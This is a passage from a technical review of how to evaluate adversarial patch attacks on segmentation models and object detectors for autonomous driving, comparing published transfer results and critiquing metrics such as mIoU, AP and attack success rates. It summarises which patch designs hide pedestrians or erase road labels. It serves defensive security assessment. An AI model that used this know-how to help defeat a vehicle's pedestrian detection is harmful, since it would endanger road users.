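Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, showed how much a stronger attack can change a model's measured robustness. They suspected that some published segmentation models only appeared robust, because making an image classifier robust normally reduces its accuracy on ordinary images, and these models had kept almost all of theirs.

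Halmosi and colleagues tested 22 models, all with some form of adversarial training. They got some from the original researchers and trained the others themselves, including all the SegPGD models, since the original ones were not public. The test images came from Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC. They ran ten attacks, two of them new, on every image, and each attack could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. For each image, they counted only the most damaging result.

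Twelve of the models had been trained on half attacked and half clean images. Their pixel accuracy, the share of correctly labelled pixels, fell from 88–93% to at most 0.5%. PSPNet trained with DDC-AT still had an mIoU of 10.8% after 100 steps in *SegPGD*, but Halmosi and colleagues reduced it to at most 0.01%. They prepared the images differently from the earlier studies, but could reproduce the published values when they used the original procedures.

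The ten models trained only on attacked images held up better. The best one's pixel accuracy fell from 93.1% to 70.6%. A smaller version's mIoU fell from 72.1% to 32.8% when averaged over classes, and from 74.1% to 13.2% when averaged over images. The drop was larger over images because the attacks mostly erased small objects.

No single attack would have produced these results on every model. One DeepLabv3 network with DDC-AT training had a clean image-wise mIoU of 49.6%. The least effective attack lowered this only to 45.3%, so a tester who used that attack alone would have called the network robust. The most effective attack lowered it to 0.6%, and using the most effective attack for each image lowered it to 0.02%.

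All these attacks made faint changes to the whole image, so the figures don't predict how the same models would respond to a patch. But the reasons for trying several attacks still apply, since a patch comes from the same kind of optimisation and can fail in the same ways.

Choosing the best attack for each image needs more care with patches, because an attacker may have to use the same patch in every scene. If two patches each succeed in 20 of 40 scenes and never in the same one, choosing the best patch for each scene gives success in all 40. An attacker who prepares for one known junction can choose this way, but someone who wears a single printed patch all day succeeds in only half of the scenes.

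### Patches that stay with their own network

An attacker without access to the target model can optimise a patch on a substitute, called a surrogate. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works for segmentation. They used six fast convolutional networks, which build up labels mainly from nearby pixels, and SegFormer, a transformer, in which distant parts of the image can directly influence each other.

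For each network they optimised one patch on the 2,975 Cityscapes training images and tested it on separate validation images. The patch measured 200 by 200 pixels, or 1.9% of the image, and always lay in the centre. The random transformations changed the photographs before the patch went in, so the patch itself never appeared tilted or at another size. This table gives the mIoU in per cent:

| Network | Random patch | Its own patch | Worst patch made for another network |
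|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-L | 89.96 | 79.14 | 89.82 |
| PIDNet-M | 86.19 | 73.16 | 86.13 |
| PIDNet-S | 86.52 | 77.91 | 86.29 |
| ICNet | 65.55 | 62.04 | 65.38 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.10 | 65.05 | 71.15 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 68.44 | 29.91 | 68.44 |
| SegFormer | 81.18 | 44.91 | 80.97 |

The patches clearly carried over to new images but hardly to other networks, even among the three sizes of PIDNet. No transferred patch lowered the mIoU by more than 0.23 points compared with random noise. Weak optimisation might explain the poor transfer of ICNet's patch, which lowered its own network's mIoU by only 3.5 points. It can't explain the poor transfer of the patches made for BiSeNetV2 and SegFormer, which lowered their own networks' mIoU by more than 36 points.

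*SegTrans* (2025) suggests that segmentation models resist transferred attacks because they use the surrounding scene to correct misclassified objects. This can only be part of the reason, since the patch made for each network overcame the same kind of correction.

Aggarwal and colleagues then used the same dataset and patch size, and mostly the same networks, but optimised one patch on two surrogates, PIDNet-S and SegFormer. An extra term in the loss favoured changes that harmed both. Compared with a random patch, the optimised patch lowered the mIoU of four other networks, which were not used to optimise it, by 6 to 15 points. BiSeNetV2's, for example, fell from 68.5% to 60.4%.

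Much of this gain came from placement. For each image, the method put the patch near poles, in areas where SegFormer's labels were uncertain. With the patch in the centre, as in the earlier study, the four networks lost only about 4 points, which is still far more than 0.23. The larger loss with the patch near poles is less certain, because the random-patch control may not have covered the same places. Its scores almost match those for Shekhar and colleagues' central random patch. Aggarwal and colleagues tested only digital images.

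Similar networks also seem to share weaknesses. *SwitchPatch* (2025) reports attack success rates of 47% to 60% for patches transferred between two transformers, SegFormer and SETR, but only 19% to 39% for patches transferred between either of them and the convolutional network DeepLabV3. These rates measure how often the patch achieved the attacker's goal, so they aren't directly comparable with losses in mIoU.

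### Patches that transfer between detectors

The 2026 studies of detectors report much stronger transfer. Yan and colleagues made patches for seven versions of YOLO and for Faster R-CNN, and tested every patch on every detector. No detector scored an AP above 45% against any of the patches. Every detector's baseline AP was 100%, as in Thys and colleagues' test.

Yan and colleagues' table heading contradicts their text about which detectors the patches were made for and which they were tested on. The text's version is more plausible, because otherwise most detectors would be far more vulnerable to another model's patch than to their own. If the text is right, Faster R-CNN keeps 28.4% on the INRIA pedestrian photographs with its own patch and 32.2% to 44.3% with patches made for YOLO. Yan and colleagues report no control patch, so it is unclear how much of the fall comes from covering part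 of the person.

Zhu and colleagues did use controls. They optimised their main patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, so SSD is the only one of their three detectors that tests transfer to an unseen model. On COCO, SSD had an mAP of 52.1% with white patches and 32.1% with the adversarial ones. Their comparison of other pairs of surrogates provides two more tests:

| Unseen detector | Surrogates | White patch | Adversarial patch |
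|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN | 52.1% | 32.1% |
| YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN, SSD | 53.8% | 28.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5, SSD | 45.6% | 33.9% |

The adversarial pattern therefore lowers an unseen detector's score by 12 to 26 points more than a white patch does. Using two surrogates isn't the main reason, since an older attack optimised on YOLOv5 alone still lowered SSD to 37.5% and Faster R-CNN to 33.6% in the same test.

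Placement and scoring probably explain more of the difference between detection and segmentation. Zhu and colleagues put a patch in the middle of every object, scaled it to the object's size, and measured how well the detector found those objects. Shekhar and colleagues put one small patch in the middle of a street scene and scored every pixel, most of them far from the patch. They also observed that patches for convolutional networks mainly affected the area around them. The choice of models matters too, since seven of Yan and colleagues' eight detectors belong to the YOLO family.

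None of these studies tested segmentation models and detectors under the same design. An assessor could compare them by putting the same patches on pedestrians for both and scoring only the pedestrians. Reporting the starting scores would also help. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), some small YOLO models lost less AP than large ones, but the smallest had started about 20 points lower with a harmless reference pattern. They had less AP to lose, so the smaller drop does not show that they were more robust.

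### What a low black-box success rate means

A low rate can be misleading, as it was for BiSeNetV2. A black-box test using only the six patches made for other networks would have found no weakness, although the patch made for BiSeNetV2 more than halved its mIoU. The black-box result didn't hold even for attackers without access to the network, because Aggarwal and colleagues later found a patch that transferred to it.

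A low attack success rate shows that the tested patches, made on specific surrogate models with a specific method, failed against this model. This is useful when the main concern is an attacker who reuses a published patch or one made for another product. It gives little assurance against an attacker who knows which public network the manufacturer started from.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of models. In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), patches for traffic signs transferred to most of the sign classifiers tested, with success rates of up to 74%, but patches from three of the four source models had little effect on a network called Gtsrb-CNN. A tester who tested only on Gtsrb-CNN would have concluded that such patches don't transfer. The study selected patches that had already succeeded on their source model, so the 74% is not the success rate for all patches the method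 produces.

A fair black-box test therefore optimises the attack on several surrogates at once, each as close to the target as possible and ideally trained on the same data. Attacks that query the target also need a large budget. According to the 2019 guide, more than 100,000 queries per attack is not unusual. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of image classifiers, quadrupled the budget of two black-box attacks to check whether a small budget explained their low success against a hardened model.

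A high black-box rate is easier to interpret. If a transferred patch beats its control patch in most scenes, the model is vulnerable, and an attacker with full access could do at least as much damage.

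## Measuring damage to segmentation

Suppose a patch makes a segmentation model label a pedestrian as road. The pedestrian is the only person in the frame and covers 4,000 of its 2,048 × 1,024 pixels. If every label was correct before the attack, pixel accuracy falls from 100% to 99.81%, while the IoU for persons falls from 100% to zero. Both figures are correct, so the assessor should choose the metric and the failure condition before the test.

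### Pixel accuracy

In a patch test, pixel accuracy should normally leave out the pixels under the patch:

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{\sum_i (1-\mu_i)\,[\hat y_i = y_i]}{\sum_i (1-\mu_i)}$$

The mask $\mu_i$ is again 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere. For pixel $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the predicted label and $y_i$ is the true label. The square bracket equals 1 when the two labels match and 0 when they don't.

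When software pastes a patch into a photograph, the true labels still describe the road or car that the patch covers. The model gets no image data from the covered area, so its errors there would count as damage even if the patch were plain grey. A patch of 300 by 600 pixels covers 8.6% of the frame and could lower the score by that many points whatever its pattern.

Leaving the patch's pixels out of the score can hide damage when the patch is on an object. If the patch is on the back of a van and the model labels that area as road, the model has missed part of the van, but the score doesn't count the error. For these tests, the assessor should also score the object's pixels, including those the patch covers, and compare the result with that of a control patch.

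Pixel accuracy counts every pixel equally, so road and buildings dominate it. Mean accuracy avoids this by computing the share of correct pixels for each true class and averaging over the classes. However, it gives little weight to false alarms. A model that labelled the whole street as "person" would score 100% for that class.

### Two ways to average IoU

For class $c$ in image $n$, let $I_{c,n}$ be the number of pixels that have the label $c$ in both the prediction and the truth, and $U_{c,n}$ the number that have it in at least one of them. An evaluator can add up the pixels of all images first, or calculate one ratio per image and average the $N$ ratios:

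$$\text{pooled IoU}_c = \frac{\sum_n I_{c,n}}{\sum_n U_{c,n}} \qquad\qquad \text{per-image IoU}_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{I_{c,n}}{U_{c,n}}$$

In a hypothetical set of three frames with one person each, the people cover 100,000, 4,000 and 4,000 pixels. A patch removes both small people from the prediction and leaves the large one unchanged. The pooled IoU is 100,000 / 108,000, or 92.6%, while the per-image IoU is (100% + 0% + 0%) / 3, or 33.3%. If the other 18 Cityscapes classes don't change, the pooled mIoU falls by only 0.4 points, although two of the three people are missing. This is also why Halmosi and colleagues measured larger losses when they averaged over images.

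In the per-image version, the ratio for a frame without people is 0/0 if the model predicts none, and zero if it wrongly labels a single pixel as a person. The evaluator has to state whether such frames count. This version also gives a distant person covering 50 pixels as much weight as someone directly in front of the car.

Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, object that mIoU is biased towards small regions. This is compatible with the example above, because the mean weights classes equally but pooling weights objects within a class by area. With 19 classes, losing every traffic light can lower mIoU by up to 5.3 points even if the lights cover only 5,000 pixels, yet one nearby pedestrian outweighs 24 distant ones. Rare classes can also distort the mean. Nesti and colleagues note that some classes in CARLA, a driving simulator,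 may score zero because they contain only a few pixels.

### When an attack counts as a success

Rony and colleagues replace mIoU with the attack pixel success rate (APSR):

$$\text{APSR} = \frac{\sum_i m_i\,[\hat y_i \neq y_i]}{\sum_i m_i}$$

The mask $m_i$ is 1 for pixels with a true label and 0 for the rest. An attack on an image succeeds if the APSR is at least 99%. Rony and colleagues call the choice of threshold arbitrary, but a strict one suited their purpose, which was to find the smallest whole-image change that ruins almost every label. For one DeepLabV3+ network on Cityscapes, the median change needed was 0.24 on a scale of 0 to 255.

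The threshold doesn't suit patches. The APSR is one minus pixel accuracy over the labelled pixels, so erasing the 4,000-pixel pedestrian gives an APSR of 0.19% and would count as a failure. An attack can reach 99% and still leave almost 21,000 pixels correct, enough to cover five such pedestrians. The APSR also includes errors that the model made before the attack, so a model with a clean accuracy of 93% has an APSR of 7% before any attack.

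*SwitchPatch* restricts the measurement to a region that the attacker has chosen. Its patches change their effect when a trigger appears in the scene, such as a traffic cone beside a patched sign. If $T$ is the part of the object's true area that lies inside the region, and $P$ the part of its predicted area that does, the partial IoU is

$$\text{PIoU} = \frac{|T \cap P|}{|T \cup P|}$$

If the region follows the object's outline exactly, it contains no pixels that could be false positives, so the PIoU is the share of the object's pixels that keep their label. A pedestrian that keeps its label on 1,000 of 4,000 pixels scores 0.25. Damage elsewhere in the image does not affect the score.

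*SwitchPatch* counts an attack on segmentation as a success if the PIoU changes by at least 0.5 and the labels with and without the trigger both match the attacker's plan. A fall from 0.90 to 0.45 is not a success under this rule, although the PIoU has halved. An object whose PIoU starts below 0.5 can't lose 0.5, so a hiding test with this rule would count no successes on objects that the model already segments poorly, which are often the distant ones.

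The reported values don't fit the definition of PIoU as overlap with the ground truth. For DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes, a patch designed to act only when the trigger appears had a PIoU of 0.867 without the trigger and 0.862 with it, yet the attack succeeded in 92.1% of cases. A successful attack should lower overlap with the ground truth, as it did in the paper's test of the detector YOLOv3, where PIoU fell from 0.898 to 0.142. The segmentation values make sense if they measure overlap with the attacker's target labels. Anyone who reports a PIoU should therefore state which label map the prediction was compared with.

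Comparing the output with the attacker's intended label map can also mislead. If the attacker wants the pedestrian to become road and everything else to stay the same, the intended map differs from the true map in only 4,000 pixels. A perfect model therefore matches 99.81% of the intended map before any attack, which is already above a 99% threshold. It is better to report two figures, as Nakka and Salzmann did: the share of targeted pixels that took the intended label and the share of other pixels that kept theirs.

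The label that replaces the correct one also matters for safety. A car would probably brake for a pedestrian whom the model labels as a cyclist, but not for one it labels as road. IoU against the ground truth counts both errors the same way. Separate confusion matrices for the control patch and the adversarial patch show how often each error occurs.

### From photographs to a printed billboard

A group at the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa tested patches on segmentation models in photographs, in a simulator and on a street. Nesti and colleagues attacked three networks fast enough for driving (ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet) and the slower PSPNet. *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022) kept the three fast networks and added pairs of patches and attacks on chosen classes.

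Both studies optimised each patch on 250 Cityscapes training images and tested it on the 500 validation images. During optimisation, the software varied the patch's size by up to 20% and moved it by up to half its width and height around the centre of the image. For pairs, it placed one patch in each half. The table gives the mIoU in per cent for the largest size, 300 by 600 pixels. Each pair consists of two smaller patches with the same total area. Where a cell has two values, the first is for the random patch and the second is for the optimised one.

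| Network | No patch | One patch, Nesti and colleagues | One patch, Rossolini and colleagues | Two patches, Rossolini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 78 | 60 / 38 | 75 / 43 | 68 / 21 |
| BiSeNet | 69 | 54 / 19 | 65 / 22 | 60 / 20 |
| DDRNet | 78 | 65 / 45 | 76 / 53 | 72 / 35 |
| PSPNet | 79 | 67 / 1 | – | – |

The random patch lowered ICNet's mIoU by 18 points in the earlier study, by Nesti and colleagues, and by 3 in the later one, by Rossolini and colleagues. Rossolini and colleagues left out the pixels under the patch, while Nesti and colleagues don't mention doing so. This probably explains most of the difference, since the networks, images and patch sizes are the same. The choice of pixels also affects how strong the attack appears. The optimised patch lowered ICNet's mIoU by 22 points more than the random one in the earlier study, and by 32 points more in the later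 one.

Pairs of patches usually did more harm than one patch of the same total area, but not always after subtracting the effect of random patches, the control. BiSeNet's mIoU was slightly lower with two large optimised patches (20%) than with one (22%). But two random patches also did more harm than one, so the optimised pattern itself accounted for 40 points of the drop with the pair and 43 with the single patch. For ICNet and DDRNet, the pair did more harm even after subtracting the control.

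Larger optimised patches also did more damage. With a single optimised patch, ICNet's mIoU was 62% at 150 by 300 pixels, 55% at 200 by 400 and 43% at 300 by 600. With random patches, it stayed at 75% or 76%.

All these patches were designed to cause as many errors of any kind as possible. Rossolini and colleagues also tried to make models label road as pavement, and pedestrians as the nearest other class. They used pairs of patches for single images because one patch rarely succeeded, then tried patches meant to work on the whole validation set. The table gives the IoU of the attacked class in per cent at the start and end of optimisation. Since optimisation begins with a random pattern, the starting value serves as a rough control.

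| Attacked class | Patches made for | ICNet | BiSeNet | DDRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | one image | 96 → 81 | 96 → 7 | 97 → 0 |
| Road | all images | 98 → 94 | 98 → 37 | 98 → 12 |
| Pedestrian | one image | 48 → 19 | 56 → 30 | 65 → 26 |
| Pedestrian | all images | 76 → 73 | 85 → 70 | 89 → 88 |

A universal patch could make two networks miss most of the road, but it barely affected how ICNet and DDRNet segmented pedestrians. The large losses in mIoU for ICNet and DDRNet are therefore weak evidence that a printed patch can hide a person from them. DDRNet would look vulnerable in a test of where it is safe to drive but robust in a test of pedestrian detection.

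The starting values for pedestrians also differ sharply, at 48–65% in the single-image rows and 76–89% in the all-image rows. The averaging method is a likely reason. For the single images, Rossolini and colleagues averaged the results of 100 separate attacks, so pedestrians who appeared small counted as much as those who appeared large, whereas a score for the whole set normally pools the pixels from all images. Road, which fills a large area in almost every image, starts at 96–98% in both sets of rows.

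For the simulator tests, the group added billboards at three places in a CARLA town and retrained the networks on images from it. The patches measured 7.5 by 3.75 metres. The group optimised some with EOT and others for the specific scene, using the exact positions of camera and billboard to draw the patch as the camera would see it. They then applied the finished patches to the virtual billboards and collected 100 new test images per scene. Averaged over three networks and three scenes, the optimised patches lowered the mIoU by this many points more than random ones did:

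| | EOT patch | Scene-specific patch |
|---|---|---|
| One billboard | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Two billboards | 1.0 | 7.2 |

Rossolini and colleagues describe the attack with two billboards as much stronger, but the average gain is modest for the scene-specific patches, and the EOT pairs did less harm than single EOT patches despite having twice the area. The damage also varied widely between scenes. A single scene-specific billboard lowered BiSeNet's score by 13 points in one scene and by 2 in each of the others.

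The CARLA scores count the billboard's own pixels, which is reasonable because a billboard in the scene has a true label. But they aren't comparable with the later Cityscapes scores, which exclude the patch. The networks also did worse in CARLA even without a patch, with an mIoU between 47% and 64% in the three scenes, so their scores had less room to fall.

For the street test, the group took 1,000 pictures from a car in their city, optimised a patch for ICNet and printed it as a 1 by 2 metre poster. Nesti and colleagues show the result only in pictures. Rossolini and colleagues had no true labels for their street video, so they covered the poster in each frame with white pixels, ran ICNet again and compared the two label maps. Their "adversarial effect" is the share of pixels outside the poster whose label differs between the two maps.

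The poster changed the labels in a considerable area around it, while a random poster did not, and the effect grew as the car came closer. In the earlier frames of one approach, less than 15% of the pixels changed label, which Rossolini and colleagues consider possibly acceptable. But in a frame of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, 15% is about 315,000 pixels, the area of nearly 80 pedestrians like the one in the first example. The percentage also doesn't show whether the changed pixels were sky or people, or whether their labels went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The white rectangle may also disturb the model, since white patches did more harm than random noise in Zhu and colleagues' tests of detectors.

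### How far the damage spreads

Both studies conclude that the damage often stays near the patch. Their evidence is mainly the label maps, since neither reports errors by distance. The affected area can still be large, since ICNet lost 32 points of mIoU outside the patch in the largest single-patch test. The conclusion doesn't extend to PSPNet, which had an mIoU of 1% and so must have mislabelled nearly everything, including objects far from the patch.

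The group's 2026 paper, *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*, examines the spread more directly, although it doesn't test printed patches. Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues changed the pixels in a square by at most 16 or 32 on a 0 to 255 scale and measured accuracy outside it for 14 segmentation models on Cityscapes. With a 100 by 100 pixel square in the centre, accuracy outside it fell from 73% to 25% for a SegFormer transformer at the smaller limit, and to 17% at the larger one. Convolutional models such as DeepLabV3 with a ResNet backbone lost much less accuracy.

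These figures combine three attacks on the same square. Each attack targeted the pixels that the model still labeled correctly, and the researchers counted a pixel as wrong if any attack had changed its label. With a larger square, SegFormer models lost about 60% of their accuracy outside the square after one attack and about 95% after five. The combined result shows how many pixels are vulnerable to at least one pattern in that place. A printed poster has only one pattern, so the result for one attack is the closer comparison.

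The paper's clean scores, which range from 71% to 83%, may not be comparable with pixel accuracies from other studies. Its formulas average over pixels, but its table labels the scores "MAcc", which usually means an average over classes.

In one example from Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues, separate attacks from the same square on road, sky and cars produced very different label maps, while an attack on all classes at once produced nearly the same map as the attack on road. They suggest that road dominated the optimisation because it has the most pixels. An assessor who wants to know about pedestrians should therefore optimise a patch against pedestrians.

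Random noise can also cause errors outside the areas it covers. When strong noise covered about half of each image in scattered squares, the small PIDNet model's accuracy in the untouched areas was 52.8%, compared with 80.0% on clean images. A larger SegFormer model's accuracy dropped only slightly, to 77.7% from 80.9%. Errors far from a patch therefore do not prove that its pattern caused them, so measurements of spread need a control patch, as other measurements do.

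A single accuracy score for all pixels outside the patch can't show how far the damage reaches. Suppose a 200 by 400 pixel patch makes the model mislabel 60% of the pixels within 100 pixels of its edge and none beyond. The model then mislabels about 91,000 pixels, or 4.5% of the area outside the patch. Another patch could lower the score by the same amount by making the model mislabel a stretch of road 600 pixels away.

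The assessor can separate the two by measuring damage in distance bands, one class at a time. Let $d_i$ be the distance from pixel $i$ to the nearest edge of the patch. For class $c$ and the band from $a$ to $b$,

$$D_c(a,b) = \frac{\#\{i : a \le d_i < b,\; y_i = c,\; \hat y_i^{\text{control}} = c,\; \hat y_i^{\text{adv}} \neq c\}}{\#\{i : a \le d_i < b,\; y_i = c,\; \hat y_i^{\text{control}} = c\}}$$

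The assessor can apply the conditional attack success rate to pixels. The denominator counts the pixels of the class that the model labels correctly with the control patch in place, and the numerator counts how many of those pixels it mislabels with the adversarial patch. For false pedestrians, the assessor can count the pixels that the model labels "person" only with the adversarial patch.

Distances in the image also have to correspond to the physical distances in the hazard. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and the stopping distance of 21 metres from the earlier example, a 5-metre gap between billboard and pedestrian spans 476 pixels, and a 1-metre gap spans 95. A patch whose effect ends at 100 pixels could therefore hide a pedestrian 1 metre from the billboard at that distance, but not one 5 metres from it. As the car approaches, both the gap and the patch grow in the image, and the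 patch's effect may reach further. The assessor should therefore record the patch's size in pixels with each curve.

Even within a band, people who cover more pixels count for more. If the data set outlines each person separately, the assessor can count people instead of pixels. For example, a person could count as lost when more than half of the pixels that were correct under the control patch change label. In the three-frame example, this rule gives two losses out of three. The assessor needs to justify the cut-off of one half, for example by reference to the smallest region that the rest of the system still treats as an obstacle.

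Published results cover only parts of such an analysis:

| Study | Damage by distance | Damage by class |
|---|---|---|
| Nakka and Salzmann | Minimum gaps of 0, 50, 100 and 150 pixels | Moving objects as one group |
| Nesti and colleagues | Pictures only | None |
| Rossolini and colleagues | Pictures only | Road, pavement, pedestrian, car |
| Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues | Inside and outside the square | Pictures only |
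| *SwitchPatch* | One chosen region | Target object only |

Nakka and Salzmann come closest to providing a distance curve, though their attacks don't use patches. Rossolini and colleagues give the most useful breakdown by class but don't include distances. The accuracy formula in the 2026 paper lets the user choose a weight for each pixel, so setting the weights to zero outside one band at a time would produce a curve. The group has published the code for both studies. An assessor could rerun the attacks and save the label maps, then calculate any of these metrics later.

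## Measuring damage to object detection

Suppose a detector finds every pedestrian in a set of photographs with a score of 0.90, and its highest-scoring false box has a score of 0.30. A patch then lowers every pedestrian's score to 0.45. The average precision (AP) is still 100%, because every pedestrian still ranks above every false box. But a car that ignores boxes scoring below 0.5 would now miss every pedestrian.

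AP covers all confidence thresholds, so it measures how well the scores separate real objects from false alarms. A deployed detector runs at one threshold, and the attack success rate (ASR) measures how many objects the patch makes it miss at that threshold. AP is more useful when nobody has chosen a threshold yet. It also falls when a patch causes false alarms, which the ASR of a hiding attack doesn't count. Zheng and colleagues use both AP and ASR as their core metrics, while Yan and colleagues rely mainly on mAP in their digital tests.

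AP can also fall sharply when the detector still detects every pedestrian. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a patch can break a pedestrian's box into several small ones, or shrink it to part of the body. If the pedestrian is 100 pixels tall, a full-width box around the top 45 rows has an IoU of 0.45. At the usual overlap threshold of 0.5, the pedestrian counts as missed and the box counts as a false alarm, though a car would probably still brake for a shorter person in the same place.

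*Fluently Lying* (2026) proposes checking for such cases by subtracting the percentage of detections lost from the relative fall in mAP. If mAP falls from 80% to 20% (a 75% relative fall) and the number of boxes falls from 1,000 to 900 (a 10% loss), the gap is 65 points. A gap this large means that most of the damage comes from misplaced, mislabelled or spurious boxes. The paper reports a gap of 63 points in one test, which used faint changes to the whole image rather than a patch.

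### Confidence and overlap thresholds

If a patch lowers scores without removing boxes, its success depends on the confidence threshold. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, varied this threshold for six detectors while keeping the patches the same. For four of these detectors, the table shows the share of people missed, with the threshold in brackets. The share counts only people the detector could still locate behind a grey patch.

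| Detector | Lowest threshold | Usual threshold | Highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 67.2% (0.1) | 78.3% (0.5) | 83.8% (0.7) |
| RT-DETRv2 | 34.7% (0.1) | 61.9% (0.5) | 68.6% (0.7) |
| YOLO-World | 11.1% (0.1) | 18.2% (0.3) | 23.1% (0.4) |
| GDINO-Tiny | 4.5% (0.1) | 63.6% (0.3) | 81.2% (0.4) |

At a threshold of 0.1, GDINO-Tiny looks more robust than YOLO-World, but at 0.3 it fails more than three times as often. The lower threshold also lets more false boxes through. The success rate doesn't reflect this, because one correct box counts as a pass however many false ones surround it. The assessor should therefore also report the false-alarm rate on clean images at the same threshold.

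The overlap (IoU) threshold matters most for models that still return a box under attack. When Liang and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 0.9, the failure rate of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B rose from 20.1% to 95.6%. InternVL3-2B's rose only from 57.7% to 62.8%, because it mostly failed by returning no box at all. A threshold of 0.9 is strict, since shifting a 40-pixel-wide box sideways by three pixels lowers the IoU to 0.86. Such a shift could matter for a robot arm gripping an object, but hardly for a car detecting whether someone is in the road.

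AP depends on the overlap threshold too, and *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) notes that studies define it differently. Some use a single threshold of 0.5, while others, such as *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), a study of radar images, one detector scored 96.7% at the single threshold and 69.1% on the average before any attack. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (2026) lists inconsistent metrics among the reasons that published attacks and defences are nearly impossible to compare thoroughly.

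A security evaluation should report its main result at the deployed system's thresholds. Testing a range of nearby thresholds then shows whether a small change would reverse the conclusion.

### Criteria for hiding, altering and creating attacks

A single success rate can't describe all three kinds of attack. The following criteria keep them apart:

| Attack | Counted over | The attack succeeds if |
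|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Real objects | no box of any class above the confidence threshold matches the object |
| Altering | Real objects | at least one box matches the object, but none has the correct class |
| Creating | Images with a patch | a box of the attacker's chosen class appears on the patch |

For hiding and altering, a box matches if its IoU with the object reaches the stated threshold, often 0.5. An altering attack aimed at a particular wrong label also has to produce that label. Many hiding tests include only boxes labelled "person", so a pedestrian labelled as a cyclist also counts as hidden, which overstates the danger for a car that brakes for both.

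A failure rate can also mislead when the patch changes its denominator. *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) reports separate rates for disappearance, hallucination and misclassification. It divides the first by the number of real objects and the other two by the number of predicted boxes. Suppose a detector returns 100 boxes, five of them with the wrong class. If a patch removes 50 correct boxes and changes no labels, the misclassification rate doubles from 5% to 10%. Dividing both disappearances and misclassifications by the number of real objects avoids this.

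For creating attacks, the usual criterion comes from Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*. Their data set contains 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches, each designed to make a detector report one of ten objects, such as an apple or a person. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, applied the criterion when they tested a defence. The attack succeeds if the detector returns a box that has

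- an IoU of at least 0.10 with the patch's own box,
- a confidence above 0.30, and
- the class that the patch was designed to produce.

The required overlap is low because a patch sometimes produces a cluster of small boxes, each covering only part of the patch. Braunegg and colleagues found that raising the minimum overlap to 0.50 made little difference, because a larger box usually accompanied the small ones. The confidence threshold was their software's standard setting, so an assessor should replace it if the deployed detector uses a different one.

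A low overlap threshold can also count a correct detection as a success for the patch. If a patch lies on a bench, a box around the whole bench has an IoU of at least 0.10 with the patch as long as the box's area is no more than ten times the patch's. Braunegg and colleagues therefore discarded boxes more than twice the size of the patch. Liu and colleagues' stated criterion doesn't include this rule, but requiring the target class removes most such cases, because patches are rarely designed to make the model detect a bench.

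Requiring the target class greatly lowered the measured success rate. Faster R-CNN returned a box of some class on 38% of the photographed patches, but a box of the intended class on only 11%. Some of the other boxes probably had little to do with the optimised pattern. Square patches often produced the label "kite" and round ones "doughnut", and Braunegg and colleagues suspect that bright colours explain many of the kites. A random pattern with the same outline and colours would therefore be a better control for an untargeted creating attack than a plain grey card.

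Small counts can make these percentages look more precise than they are. Liu and colleagues report that their defence reduced targeted success on 138 photographs from 7.97% to 2.17%, or from 11 photographs to three. Each photograph shows one of only six patches.

*DisPatch* (2025) uses the same thresholds for untargeted attacks and adds an mAP that treats the patch as the object to find. A lower mAP then means a better defence, the reverse of its usual meaning. This mAP requires an IoU of 0.5, so it would ignore a cluster of small boxes that still counts as a successful attack under the other criterion.

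### A stricter test for hidden pedestrians

Cao and colleagues propose a metric that ignores badly placed boxes. Their practical attack success rate (PASR) treats a pedestrian as hidden only if no reported box touches the pedestrian's true box. An attack on an image succeeds if it hides at least one person:

$$\text{PASR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\text{some person in image } t \text{ has IoU} = 0 \text{ with every reported box}\big]$$

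Here $T$ is the number of images in which the detector found at least one person before the attack, and the square bracket again equals 1 or 0.

They compared their patch, P³A, with earlier ones. This table shows results for the detector YOLO v3, averaged over eight data sets. The attackers optimised the three adversarial patches on YOLO v2, so the results measure how well the patches transfer to a different detector.

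| Patch | mAP | ASR | PASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.6% | 12.1% | 17.0% |
| AdvTshirt | 66.8% | 32.6% | 39.8% |
| T-SEA | 32.2% | 52.3% | 36.2% |
| P³A | 16.5% | 67.4% | 50.2% |

T-SEA lowers mAP far more than AdvTshirt does, but it completely hides a person in slightly fewer images. Much of the damage from T-SEA must therefore come from boxes that are badly placed but still touch the person. P³A does the most damage on all three metrics. Its average PASR on seven driving data sets, over patches made on eight different detectors, was 55%, compared with 46% for T-SEA.

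PASR counts an attack on an image as successful if the patch hides at least one person. This is why the random patch has a higher PASR than ASR, even though anyone hidden under PASR also counts as missed under ASR. A patch that hides each person with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, succeeds in 23% of images with five people. In a crowd, PASR can also understate the attack's effect, because a hidden pedestrian counts as detected if a neighbour's box overlaps them by one pixel.

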